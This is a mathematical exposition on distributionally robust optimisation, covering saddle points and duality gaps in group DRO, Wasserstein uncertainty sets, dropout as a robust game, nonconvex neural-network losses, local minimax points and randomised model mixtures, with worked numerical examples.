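Balancing the groups, a common remedy for uneven data, gives a prediction of 0.65 and a worst loss of 0.802. Modest errors in the weights raise the worst loss only slightly in this example. With a weight of 0.25 on A instead of 0.2, the prediction is 0.525 and the worst loss is 0.704.

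Retraining on the right mixture must return the robust prediction, because the loss is strictly convex in the intercept. With more features, this depends on the data. The curvature is zero along a direction $v$ if $x^\top v=0$ for every example with positive weight under $Q^*$, and the adversary may well give a whole group no weight. Suppose one feature identifies each person's group. The model can then predict 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and its worst loss is 0.673, on B. The saddle point exists, but the least favourable distribution $Q^*$ puts all its weight on B, so a model retrained on it could make any prediction for A, including one with a far higher loss than 0.673.

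### The adversary as an entropy maximiser

The column of weighted losses in the table is a list of entropies. If a share $s$ of a mixture is positive, the expected loss of a prediction $p$ splits into two parts:

$$-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p)=H(s)+D(s\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$ is the entropy of the label and $D(s\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true share to the prediction. The divergence is never negative and vanishes at $p=s$. An adversary who commits first therefore receives exactly $H(s)$, and does best with the permitted mixture of highest entropy. By mixing A and B it can produce any share between 0.4 and 0.9. Entropy peaks at 0.5, which lies in that range.

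If 60 per cent of group B were positive instead of 40, the permitted shares would run from 0.6 to 0.9. The adversary would choose 0.6, the share nearest to 0.5, by putting all the weight on B. The robust prediction would then be 0.6, with losses of 0.673 on B and 0.551 on A, so a robust model need not equalise the group losses.

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid gave the general account in a 2004 paper on game theory and maximum entropy. The principle of maximum entropy recommends that someone who knows only certain facts about a distribution should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that fits those facts. Critics had asked why, and Grünwald and Dawid answer that, under suitable conditions, predicting with this distribution gives the lowest worst-case logarithmic loss over all distributions that fit the facts. The same saddle point then solves both problems, maximising entropy and minimising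 worst-case loss. They extend the idea to other losses by defining the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve on it. For squared error, this generalised entropy is the variance.

In the intercept example, the robust prediction is 0.5, which gives no information about the label. It is right for neither group, and its loss is the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. It is optimal only if the goal is to minimise the worst-case loss over all mixtures of the groups and the model cannot tell the groups apart.

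With features, the decomposition has the same form, but the model may be unable to match the true probabilities:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta,Q)=H_Q(y\mid x)+\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[D\big(Q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the labels are, even for someone who knows $Q$. The second measures how badly the best logistic regression fits. The least favourable distribution maximises the sum, so it may put high weight on a group with noisy labels or on one whose labels follow a perfectly regular pattern that no linear score can represent. The weights alone do not distinguish the two cases.

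The reversed problem is a concave maximisation for any model, including a neural network, because a minimum of functions that are linear in $Q$ is concave in $Q$. Shafiee and colleagues point out that it is still considerably harder than finding the worst distribution for one fixed model, where the objective is linear. Each evaluation of the concave objective requires a complete training run.

### What "automatic" leaves out

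A robust model may not exist even when the loss is convex. If every label in both groups is positive, the intercept model has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$ on each group. This is the earlier example of a loss with no minimum and hence no saddle point. Logistic regression with features has the same problem on any data that it can separate perfectly.

The worst-case risk can still have a minimum at a finite $\theta$ when a model can separate one of the groups. If all of group A is positive but only 40 per cent of group B is, the loss on B rises without limit as $\theta$ goes to either plus or minus infinity, and the robust prediction is still $p=0.5$. In general, the minimum is at a finite $\theta$ if the expected loss under one permitted distribution rises without limit in every direction, because the worst-case risk is at least as large and so must rise without limit too.

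The usual fix is either to bound the parameters, which is what a compact $\Theta$ means in practice, or to add a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. The penalty is the same under every distribution, so it does not change the adversary's problem, and it makes the loss strictly convex and rising in every direction. In the example where all labels are positive, a penalty with $\lambda=0.01$ gives $\theta\approx2.82$, a prediction of about 0.94. With either fix, the saddle point is that of the bounded or penalised problem, and ordinary training on $Q^*$ recovers the robust model only under the same bound or penalty.

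The uncertainty set must also be convex. Suppose the adversary may present group A or group B but no mixture of them. The worst-case loss of a fixed model stays the same, because no mixture is worse than the worse group, so the robust prediction is still 0.5 and the min-max value is still 0.693. But if the adversary has to commit first, it gets a loss of only 0.325 from A and 0.673 from B. The max-min value therefore falls to 0.673, leaving a duality gap of 0.020. Training on A gives a prediction of 0.9 and training on B gives 0.4, so the robust model doesn't minimise the loss on either permitted distribution.

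The model given group membership as a feature also has a worst loss of 0.673. An adversary who must name a single group in advance gives the model-builder the same information as that feature. If the adversary can mix groups, the model-builder no longer knows which group an example comes from. Adding all mixtures of the distributions in a finite list doesn't change which model is robust, and it supplies the distribution needed to form a saddle point with that model.

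Finally, the expected loss has to be upper semicontinuous in $Q$. This holds with finitely many groups, since $Q$ is then a list of weights. Sagawa and colleagues derive continuity in both arguments from the continuity of the loss in $\theta$, but this is not enough for larger uncertainty sets, where how the loss varies with the data also matters.

### When the adversary can move the data

The difficulty arises with Wasserstein balls even for logistic regression. Suppose there is a single training example with one feature, equal to 0, and a negative label. For a model with $\theta=1$, the loss at feature value $z$ is $\ln(1+e^z)$. The adversary can move probability as long as the amount moved times the distance stays within a budget of 1. Moving a tenth of the probability to $z=10$ uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of 1.624. Moving a hundredth to $z=100$ also uses the whole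 budget but gives 1.686.

By moving an ever smaller share of the probability ever further away, the adversary can bring the loss as close as it likes to $\ln 2+1=1.693$. No distribution reaches this value, because the slope of the loss is below 1 everywhere, so each unit of distance adds slightly less than one unit of loss. If $\theta$ may range from 1 to 2, the robust model is $\theta=1$ and the duality gap is zero, but there is no saddle point because the adversary has no best distribution.

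If the cost is the squared distance, a share $1/n$ of the probability can travel only as far as $\sqrt n$, and its contribution to the expected loss shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The adversary does best by moving all the probability to $z=1$, which gives a loss of $\ln(1+e)=1.313$.

Shafiee and colleagues extend this to a general theorem for uncertainty sets based on transport costs. They assume throughout that $\Theta$ is closed and convex and that the loss is convex in $\theta$. They state separate conditions for each of the two players.

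- For the model-builder, the loss must be lower semicontinuous in $\theta$, some model must have a finite worst-case risk, and under at least one permitted distribution the models with an expected loss below any given level must form a compact set. The two values are then equal and a robust model exists. (Losses that can be negative need a further integrability condition, which logistic loss satisfies trivially.)
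- For the adversary, the transport cost must be at least the $p$-th power of a suitable distance, the reference distribution must have a finite moment of the matching kind, and the loss must grow more slowly than that $p$-th power as the data move away. The two values are then equal and a least favourable distribution exists.

The game has a saddle point when both sets of conditions hold, along with mild requirements that rule out infinite values. Logistic loss grows linearly in the features, so it fails the growth condition when the cost is plain distance and meets it when the cost is squared distance, consistent with the example.

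These conditions place few restrictions on the transport cost, which need not be symmetric or convex. The reference distribution need not consist of finitely many points. If the possible examples form a compact set, the theorem even covers the cost that equals 1 for any move, however short, which produces a total-variation ball. An earlier theorem, which Shafiee and colleagues generalise, required quadratic costs, smooth non-negative losses and an empirical reference distribution. However, the proof needs convexity in $\theta$, so the theorem does not extend to neural networks under the same attacks.

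A saddle point can exist without being easy to compute. Shafiee and colleagues give a finite convex programme for finding a least favourable distribution, but it requires the loss to be a maximum of finitely many functions, each convex in $\theta$ and concave in the data. The hinge loss of support vector machines qualifies because it is the larger of zero and a linear function of the score. The logistic loss does not qualify because it curves upwards in the features, so this programme cannot be used to compute its saddle point when one exists.

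### Dropout: one best reply to every model

In some games the adversary has a single distribution that is worst for every model at once. A saddle point then needs no minimax theorem. If $Q^*$ is a best reply to every $\theta$, the worst-case risk of $\theta$ is simply $L(\theta,Q^*)$, and

$$\min_\theta\max_Q L(\theta,Q)=\min_\theta L(\theta,Q^*)\le\max_Q\min_\theta L(\theta,Q).$$

The max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value, so the two are equal. This argument requires only that the model-builder has a minimiser on $Q^*$. Neither the loss nor the uncertainty set has to be convex.

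Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, showed that dropout training corresponds to such a game. Dropout deletes each feature at random with probability $\delta$ during training and multiplies the remaining ones by $1/(1-\delta)$, which keeps each feature's average unchanged. In the game, the adversary multiplies each feature $x_j$ by random noise $\xi_j$. It may choose any noise distribution that has mean 1, lies between 0 and $b=1/(1-\delta)$, and is independent across features and of the data. For generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression, the researchers prove that dropout noise is the adversary's best choice whatever the model's parameters are.

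The reason is that the loss is convex in the noise. Hold the noise on all other features fixed and write the loss as a convex function $c(\xi_j)$. Between 0 and $b$, a convex function lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$c(\xi_j)\le\left(1-\frac{\xi_j}{b}\right)c(0)+\frac{\xi_j}{b}\,c(b).$$

Since $\xi_j$ has mean 1, the average of the right-hand side is $\delta\,c(0)+(1-\delta)\,c(b)$ for every permitted distribution. Dropout noise reaches this bound because it takes only the values 0 and $b$, with probabilities $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The noise is independent across features, so the same argument applies to each feature in turn.

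For instance, in a logistic regression with one feature, an example with a score of 2 and a positive label has a loss of 0.127 without noise. With $\delta=0.5$, the worst permitted noise makes the score 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which raises the expected loss to 0.356.

The uncertainty set in this game is not convex. It contains only distributions whose noise is independent across features, and a mixture of two such distributions usually lacks that independence. Sion's theorem therefore does not apply directly, but the game still has a saddle point.

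It also guarantees that, for any test distribution that permitted noise can produce from the training data, the trained model's expected loss is at most its training loss under dropout. As Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge, this guarantee generally does not cover the true distribution, because multiplicative noise generally cannot produce that distribution from a finite sample. They therefore shrink $\delta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training examples, choosing the constant so that, in large samples, the training loss exceeds the true expected loss with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

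Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to a class of neural networks with one hidden layer, where the noise is applied to the hidden units instead of the input features. The loss of such a network is generally not convex in all its parameters. A saddle point still exists because the adversary's best response does not depend on those parameters, but the model-builder must find a global minimum of the dropout loss.

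## What fails, and what survives, when the loss is not convex in the parameters?

Neural network classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the same loss as logistic regression. For a positive label and an output score $s$, this loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which is convex in $s$ but not in the network's weights, which produce $s$.

A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows why the loss can fail to be convex in the parameters. The network multiplies its input by a weight $b$ and the result by a weight $a$, so for an input of 1 the score is $ab$. The score is 4 and the loss is 0.018 both when $a=b=2$ and when $a=b=-2$. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0 and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. A convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

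For a general score $f_\theta(x)$, the second derivative of the loss $\ell$ has two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell=\ell''(f_\theta)\,\nabla f_\theta\nabla f_\theta^\top+\ell'(f_\theta)\,\nabla^2 f_\theta.$$

The first part never gives negative curvature, because $\ell$ is convex in the score. The second part is zero in logistic regression, where the score is linear in $\theta$, but it can have either sign in a network. At $a=b=0$ only the second part remains, and the curvature along the line $a=b$ is $-0.5$.

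If the loss were convex, a wide network could also do no better than one with a single hidden unit. Reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the predictions unchanged, so all the reordered copies of a network have the same loss. Under convexity, averaging the parameters of these copies would give a network that does at least as well as the original. All hidden units in this averaged network are identical, so a single unit could replace them.

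Nonconvexity alone does not create a duality gap, though. In group DRO, the min-max and max-min values depend only on which combinations of group losses the models can achieve. The network with score $ab$ can produce any score, so on the two groups of the intercept example it achieves the same pairs of losses as logistic regression with only an intercept, and its gap is therefore zero. A gap can arise when no model achieves the compromises between group losses that a convex loss would have guaranteed.

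### A robust model that no weighting returns

Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one parameter between 0 and 1. They specify the two loss functions by drawing them. The robust model $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6. If the weight on $z_1$ is at least as large as the weight on $z_2$, minimising the weighted loss gives another model, $\theta_1$, whose worst-case loss is 1.0. Weights that favour $z_2$ give a third model, $\theta_2$, with the same problem in reverse. (A misprint in the paper attaches the 1.0 to $\theta^*$ instead of $\theta_1$.)

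Suppose $\theta_1$ has a low loss $c$ on $z_1$ and a loss of 1 on $z_2$, $\theta_2$ has the reverse, and $\theta^*$ has a loss of 0.6 on both. The weighted loss of $\theta^*$ is 0.6 under any weights. With equal weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ each have a weighted loss of $(1+c)/2$, and with unequal weights one of them has a lower loss than that. If $c$ is below 0.2, then under every weighting at least one of them beats $\theta^*$. With $c=0$ and no other models, the max-min value is 0.5 and the min-max value is 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.1.

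The weights here apply to individual data points, so finer groups would not help. Sagawa and colleagues add that even where suitable weights exist, they depend on $\theta^*$, and finding them means solving the dual DRO problem, so reweighting is no easier than DRO.

### A larger gap, in numbers

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give an example with explicit formulas. With 0.01 as the small constant that they leave open, the two group losses are

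$$L_1(\theta)=\tanh(1+\theta)+0.01\,\theta^2,\qquad L_2(\theta)=\tanh(1-\theta)+0.01\,\theta^2.$$

A figure caption in the 2021 preprint gives $\tanh(1+\theta)$ for both losses; the published version has the correct pair. $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ to 1 and flattens at both ends. These losses can be negative, but adding 1 to both would change neither the models nor the gap.

The first loss is larger when $\theta>0$, and the second is larger when $\theta<0$. In both cases the larger loss grows as $\theta$ moves away from 0, so the robust model is $\theta=0$, with a loss of $\tanh 1\approx 0.762$ on both groups.

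With equal weights, the average loss simplifies to

$$\tfrac12L_1(\theta)+\tfrac12L_2(\theta)=\frac{\sinh 2}{\cosh 2+\cosh 2\theta}+0.01\,\theta^2.$$

The average loss has zero slope and a curvature of $-0.62$ at $\theta=0$, so the robust model is a local maximum. The minimum is 0.104, at $\theta\approx\pm2.76$. By symmetry, equal weights are also the adversary's best choice when it moves first. The duality gap is therefore $0.762-0.104$, or about 0.657 using unrounded values, and no $\varepsilon$-saddle point exists for $\varepsilon$ below 0.328.

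| Weights on groups 1 and 2 | Model after training | Weighted loss | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.76 (or −2.76) | 0.104 | 1.075 | −0.866 | 1.075 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.84 | −0.090 | 1.080 | −0.870 | 1.080 |
| 0 and 1 | 3.07 | −0.874 | 1.094 | −0.874 | 1.094 |

Weights that favour group 1 give the same result with the groups swapped. In each convex example, some weighting had a robust model among its minimisers. Here, the best weighting gives a worst loss of 1.075, about 41 per cent above the lowest achievable.

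Whether a saddle point exists depends on the size of the penalty. With $0.35\,\theta^2$ in place of $0.01\,\theta^2$, the average loss has its global minimum at $\theta=0$, so the robust model and equal weights form a saddle point. Neither group loss is convex, however, because the second derivative of $\tanh$ falls to $-0.77$ and the penalty adds only $0.70$.

### Compromises that weighted sums miss

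If we plot each model as a point whose coordinates are its losses on the two groups, minimising a weighted loss amounts to sliding a straight line up from below until it first touches the set of points. The models that cannot be improved for one group without harming the other form the Pareto front, and the line cannot touch any part of the front that bulges away from it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes this point about training one network on several tasks, where minimising a weighted sum of losses finds solutions only on the convex part of the front. In the $\tanh$ example, the robust model lies at $(0.762, 0.762)$, and the segment joining the two trained models passes below the robust model, through $(0.104, 0.104)$.

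Both counterexamples are curves in one variable, but *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that a network with two linear layers is also nonconvex enough for weighted sums of the losses to miss some of the best trade-offs, including balanced ones.

A network with one hidden unit makes the problem concrete. Let the examples have two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let three groups have the targets

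$$x_1,\qquad \tfrac12x_1+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2,\qquad -\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2.$$

The hidden unit computes $u_1x_1+u_2x_2$, and the network multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each group. The loss is the squared error, which is convex in the outputs. The three groups' targets correspond to directions in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. With the best output weight, a group's loss is $\sin^2$ of the angle between its target's direction and the direction of $(u_1,u_2)$.

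The worst group's loss is lowest when the hidden unit points along one of the targets, say the first. The losses are then 0, 0.75 and 0.75, so the min-max value is 0.75. If the adversary chooses the group weights first, its best choice is equal weights, which make the average loss 0.5 in every direction. No other weights can guarantee a higher loss, because under any weights the loss averaged over all directions is 0.5. The gap between the min-max and max-min values is therefore 0.25. With a second hidden unit, the network could fit all three targets exactly, and the gap would be zero.

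Unlike in the $\tanh$ example, a dataset can reproduce a robust model in this example even though no saddle point exists. Training with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 returns the robust model that points along the first target. These weights are not a worst-case distribution for that model, because an adversary would take all the weight off the first group, whose loss is zero.

### The robust model is still a stationary point

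Słowik and Bottou prove that part of the saddle-point condition still holds without convexity. In their Theorem 1, they assume finitely many groups, differentiable group losses, and parameters that can take any real values. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the worst-case risk, then the loss on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient at $\theta^*$. The theorem also covers DRO with calibration constants.

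The proof asks whether any small step would improve all the relevant groups at once. Take the gradients at $\theta^*$ of the groups tied for the highest loss, and let $A$ be the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose $A$ does not contain zero, and let $u$ be the point of $A$ closest to zero. Every other point $a$ of $A$ then satisfies $\langle u,a\rangle\ge\lVert u\rVert^2$, because otherwise a short move from $u$ towards $a$ would lead closer to zero. Now change the parameters from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*-tu$ for a small positive $t$. For each tied group,

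$$L_g(\theta^*-tu)=L_g(\theta^*)-t\,\langle u,\nabla L_g(\theta^*)\rangle+o(t)\le L_g(\theta^*)-t\,\lVert u\rVert^2+o(t).$$

All the highest losses fall, and the other groups start strictly lower, so a small enough step cannot bring them to the top. The worst-case risk therefore falls, which contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. So $A$ contains zero, and there are weights with

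$$\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta^*)=0.$$

Słowik and Bottou include all the groups in $A$. Restricting $A$ to the groups tied for the highest loss at $\theta^*$ gives a slightly stronger result, because the mixture is then a worst-case distribution for $\theta^*$ and the left saddle-point inequality holds. The right inequality requires $\theta^*$ to minimise the loss on the mixture, but without convexity we only know that the gradient of that loss is zero at $\theta^*$. For convex losses, a zero gradient implies a global minimum, so both inequalities hold.

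In the $\tanh$ example, the slopes at $\theta=0$ are 0.42 and $-0.42$, which cancel under equal weights. In the three-group network, the second and third groups are tied, with weight one half each. If the hidden unit turns by an angle $\varphi$ away from the first target and the output weights adjust, the loss on this mixture is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cos2\varphi$. Its slope is zero at $\varphi=0$, but the loss there is the maximum over all directions of the hidden unit.

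Networks with rectified linear units are not differentiable everywhere, so the theorem does not cover them directly, although Słowik and Bottou expect that one-sided versions could replace the gradients. They also extend the result to infinite families of distributions under an extra condition.

### From a mixture back to a DRO problem

Theorem 3 of Słowik and Bottou goes in the other direction. Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the loss on some mixture of the groups. Then $\theta^*$ is also a local minimum of the DRO problem

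$$\min_\theta\max_g\,\{L_g(\theta)-r_g\},\qquad r_g=L_g(\theta^*).$$

With these calibration constants, every shifted loss is zero at $\theta^*$. If $\theta^*$ were not a local minimum of the calibrated problem, there would be models arbitrarily close to it with a lower loss on every group. These models would also have a lower loss on the mixture, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for global minima.

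Equal weights in the $\tanh$ example give $\theta=2.76$, which solves the calibrated problem with $r_1=1.075$ and $r_2=-0.866$. The theorem holds because the constants come from the trained model. It guarantees only that no nearby model improves every group at once, not that a loss of 1.075 on one group is as acceptable as $-0.866$ on the other. Someone who wanted the lowest worst-case loss would not find them equally acceptable.

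Theorems 1 and 3 do not combine into an equivalence, because Theorem 1 shows only that a robust model is a stationary point on some mixture of the groups, while Theorem 3 assumes a local minimum. If every tied group's loss has positive curvature at $\theta^*$ in all directions, so does every mixture of them, and the stationary point is a local minimum. In the $\tanh$ example, both groups' losses have a curvature of $-0.62$ at $\theta=0$, so no weights can make it a local minimum. Even a local minimum would not be enough for a saddle point, which requires a global minimum.

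In their abstract, Słowik and Bottou write that for every DRO problem there is a data distribution on which learning is equivalent to solving that problem. Their example contradicts this if learning means minimising the loss. They expect this discrepancy to disappear in large networks, whose loss they describe as nearly flat except in a few directions of positive curvature, but acknowledge that a definitive statement needs more evidence and a formal framework.

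### Why Lagrangian algorithms pass over such models

One common way to solve DRO problems rewrites them with an extra variable $M$: minimise $M$ subject to $L_g(\theta)-r_g\le M$ for every group. A Lagrangian method attaches a price $q_g$ to each constraint and looks for the best prices. The prices must add up to one, and the problem becomes

$$\max_q\left\{\min_\theta\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)-\sum_g q_gr_g\right\}.$$

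Without calibration constants, this is the reversed game, in which the adversary commits first. In the $\tanh$ example, even a perfect solver would therefore end with the value 0.104 and the models $\pm2.76$.

Słowik and Bottou describe an algorithm that retrains the model repeatedly, shifting weight towards the groups with the highest losses and starting each round from the last model. Suppose training begins with equal weights and settles at $\theta=2.76$. Group 1 has the higher loss, so its weight grows. The local minimum moves left, but only to about 1.37, and the loss on group 1 falls only from 1.075 to 1.00. This local minimum vanishes when the weight on group 1 passes 0.932.

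The next round of training moves $\theta$ to about $-3.04$, where the loss is $-0.87$ on group 1 and 1.09 on group 2. Training does not stop at $\theta=0$ because the loss at the current weights has a slope of 0.36 there. Group 2 then gains weight until the model jumps back. Every round ends with a worst loss of at least 1.00, although a model between the two valleys has a worst loss of 0.762.

Słowik and Bottou conclude that such stationary points are of little concern, because the algorithm will not find them and larger networks will probably not have them. The first reason concerns the choice of algorithm, and the model's worst-case loss is still 0.313 above the optimum. Słowik and Bottou interpret the jump as a sign that the model may lack the capacity to perform well on both groups. The three-group network is consistent with that interpretation, since adding one hidden unit removes its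 gap.

### Local minimax points

Even a local saddle point, a pair that satisfies both saddle-point inequalities against small changes, may not exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example $\sin(x+y)$, where the minimising player chooses $x$ and the maximising player chooses $y$. At every stationary point the curvatures in $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, so whenever one player is at a local optimum, the other is at its locally worst point.

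They argue that the local saddle point is the wrong notion for a game in which one player moves first. Their alternative, the local minimax point, allows the second player to respond. In the notation of group DRO, a pair $(\theta^*,q^*)$ is a local minimax point if $q^*$ is a local maximum of $L(\theta^*,q)$ and, for every sufficiently small radius $\eta>0$, $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of

$$g_\eta(\theta)=\max_{\lVert q-q^*\rVert\le\eta}L(\theta,q).$$

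*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets this as small-scale robust optimisation, in which the first player guards against a range of replies that can be arbitrarily narrow.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference between a local saddle point and a local minimax point with $-x^2+5xy-y^2$. If $y$ stays at 0, the function is $-x^2$, so $x=0$ is the worst choice for the minimising player. If the maximising player can respond to $x$, its best reply is $y=2.5x$. The function then equals $5.25x^2$, so $x=0$ is the best choice. The origin is therefore a local minimax point but not a local saddle point.

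The same thing happens in the $\tanh$ example. At $\theta=0$ both groups have the same loss, so equal weights are as good for the adversary as any others. If it may move the weight on group 1 by up to $\eta$ from one half, its best reply to a small $\theta$ gives a loss of about

$$0.762-0.31\,\theta^2+0.84\,\eta\,|\theta|.$$

Close enough to zero, the last term outweighs the negative curvature, however small $\eta$ is. The robust model with equal weights is therefore a local minimax point, even though it is a local maximum of the loss under those weights.

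Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, but local minimax points may also fail to exist. In these general games, a global solution of the min-max problem need not even be stationary. Jin and colleagues give the example $0.2xy-\cos y$, where $x=0$ is optimal and the best replies are $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, but the slope in $x$ is nonzero at both replies. A DRO adversary could mix the two replies equally so that the slopes cancel. This is why Theorem 1 can guarantee a stationary point when the general theory cannot.

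Because the group DRO loss is linear in $q$, it has zero curvature in the adversary's choice. It therefore cannot pass the usual second-order test for a local minimax point, which requires the loss to curve strictly downwards in that choice. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) removes this requirement from the analysis of one algorithm and notes that simpler gradient methods may avoid desirable points that are degenerate in this way.

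### Worst-case risk without a saddle point

The worst-case risk is just as meaningful an objective when the loss is not convex. If the loss is continuous and the parameters are bounded, a robust model still exists, and practitioners normally fix the model before they know which distribution it will be used on.

Jin and colleagues recall that if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$, then adding $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the worst-case risk makes it convex. Any kinks in the worst-case risk therefore point down, like the letter V, and never up. They analyse a method that repeatedly finds a nearly worst distribution for the current model and takes one gradient step under that distribution.

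From $\theta=2.76$ in the $\tanh$ example, this method would descend the loss of group 1 to a point near $\theta=0$, the model that the Lagrangian algorithm misses. But Jin and colleagues guarantee only an approximately stationary point of the worst-case risk, which may be far from the best model. Finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for all such problems.

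Nonconvexity harms certificates more than the objective itself, because the saddle point gap of a pair is never below the duality gap. In the $\tanh$ example, the best certificate for $\theta=0$ therefore guarantees only that the excess worst-case risk is at most 0.657, although the true excess is zero. Comparing worst-case risks directly still ranks the models correctly.

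## Does mixing several models restore the saddle point?

The duality gap disappears if the model-builder may draw a model at random, as long as the adversary has to fix its distribution before the draw. Game theorists call such a random choice a mixed strategy. If the model-builder draws $\theta_i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected loss on a distribution $Q$ is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L(\theta_i,Q).$$

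The expected loss under a mixed strategy is linear in the probabilities, however irregular the loss is in $\theta$. The set of mixed strategies is also convex, so the minimising player's problem has the convexity that minimax theorems require.

In the $\tanh$ example, $\theta=2.76$ has a loss of 1.075 on group 1 and $-0.866$ on group 2, and $\theta=-2.76$ has the same losses with the groups swapped. Drawing each model with probability one half gives both groups an expected loss of 0.104. No model has a loss below 0.104 under equal group weights, so no mixture does either. The mixture and the equal weights therefore form a saddle point with value 0.104, compared with a worst-case risk of 0.762 for the best single model.

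Randomising over models does not change the max-min value, because once the adversary has committed, the average of several models' losses cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The duality gap of the original game equals the amount by which randomising lowers the min-max value.

### Why $m$ models are enough

Suppose there are $m$ groups, the group losses are continuous, and the parameters are bounded. Each model gives a list of $m$ group losses, and the mixed strategies achieve every weighted average of these lists. These averages form a closed, bounded, convex set. Let $u^*$ be a list in this set whose largest entry is as small as possible, and call that entry $v$. The separating-hyperplane argument for convex losses also applies to this set and gives group weights $q$ under which every list in the set has a weighted sum of at least $v$.

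Finitely many models are enough to produce $u^*$. Each has a loss of at least $v$ under the weights $q$, but their average loss is at most $v$ because no entry of $u^*$ exceeds $v$. So each has a weighted loss of exactly $v$.

Now suppose the mixture contains more than $m$ models, all with positive probability. The $m$ equations

$$\sum_i c_i L_g(\theta_i)=0\qquad\text{for every group } g$$

then have more unknowns than equations, so they have a solution in which the $c_i$ are not all zero. Multiplying each equation by $q_g$ and adding them up gives $v\sum_i c_i=0$. We may assume $v>0$, since adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the game, so the $c_i$ sum to zero. Replacing each $p_i$ by $p_i+tc_i$ therefore keeps the total probability at one and leaves every group's expected loss unchanged. Increase $t$ from zero until one of the probabilities reaches zero, drop that model, and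 repeat until at most $m$ remain.

Some games need all $m$ models. If model $i$ has a loss of 0 on group $i$ and 1 on every other group, group $i$ has an expected loss of $1-p_i$, and only equal probabilities minimise the largest expected loss. The three-group network with one hidden unit needs just two models. A hidden unit that points along the first target gives losses of 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and one at right angles to it gives 1, 0.25 and 0.25. An equal mixture of the two has an expected loss of 0.5 on every group, which is the max-min value.

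The bound does not depend on network size, because the adversary controls only $m$ weights. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, study games in which both players choose neural networks. Their bound on the number of models in an approximately optimal mixture grows with the number of parameters and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

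### Finding the mixture by repeated play

The proof shows that a small mixture exists but not how to find it. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved the minimax theorem for finite games by letting one player learn from round to round while the other always gives a best reply. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, use this idea for robust training. In their version the adversary learns, and a training routine, which they call an oracle, supplies the replies. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and all groups start with equal weight. Each round $t$ has three steps:

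1. The adversary gives group $g$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\eta\sum_{s<t}L_g(\theta_s))$, so groups with high losses so far gain weight.
2. The oracle returns a model $\theta_t$ whose loss under these weights $q_t$ is within $\delta$ of the lowest possible.
3. The adversary records the loss of $\theta_t$ on each group.

After $T$ rounds, the procedure outputs a mixture that draws each of the $T$ models with equal probability.

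The adversary's regret is the difference between what it would have earned per round by always choosing the best single group in hindsight and what it actually earned. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln m/T}$, the multiplicative update keeps the regret below $r_T=\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$ whatever models the oracle returns. Writing $v$ for the max-min value, we get

$$\max_g\frac1T\sum_t L_g(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t L(\theta_t,q_t)+r_T\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\min_\theta L(\theta,q_t)+\delta+r_T\;\le\;v+\delta+r_T.$$

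The left-hand side is the worst-case risk of the mixture. The first inequality follows from the regret bound, the second uses the quality of the oracle, and the third holds because no choice of weights can force a loss above $v$. The same chain shows that the mixture and the average of the adversary's weights have a saddle point gap of at most $\delta+r_T$. More rounds reduce $r_T$ but not $\delta$.

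Chen and colleagues state the result for an oracle whose loss is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum. Their bound is $\alpha\tau+\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$, where $\tau$ is the worst-case risk of the best single model. The chain above has $v$ in place of $\tau$, and $v$ is lower than $\tau$ whenever there is a duality gap.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) applies the procedure to the error rates of demographic groups. With an exact oracle and $m$ groups, the procedure needs $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Four groups require 278 training runs for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 6,932 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The number of groups matters much less, since 1,000 groups would require 1,382 runs for $\varepsilon=0.05$.

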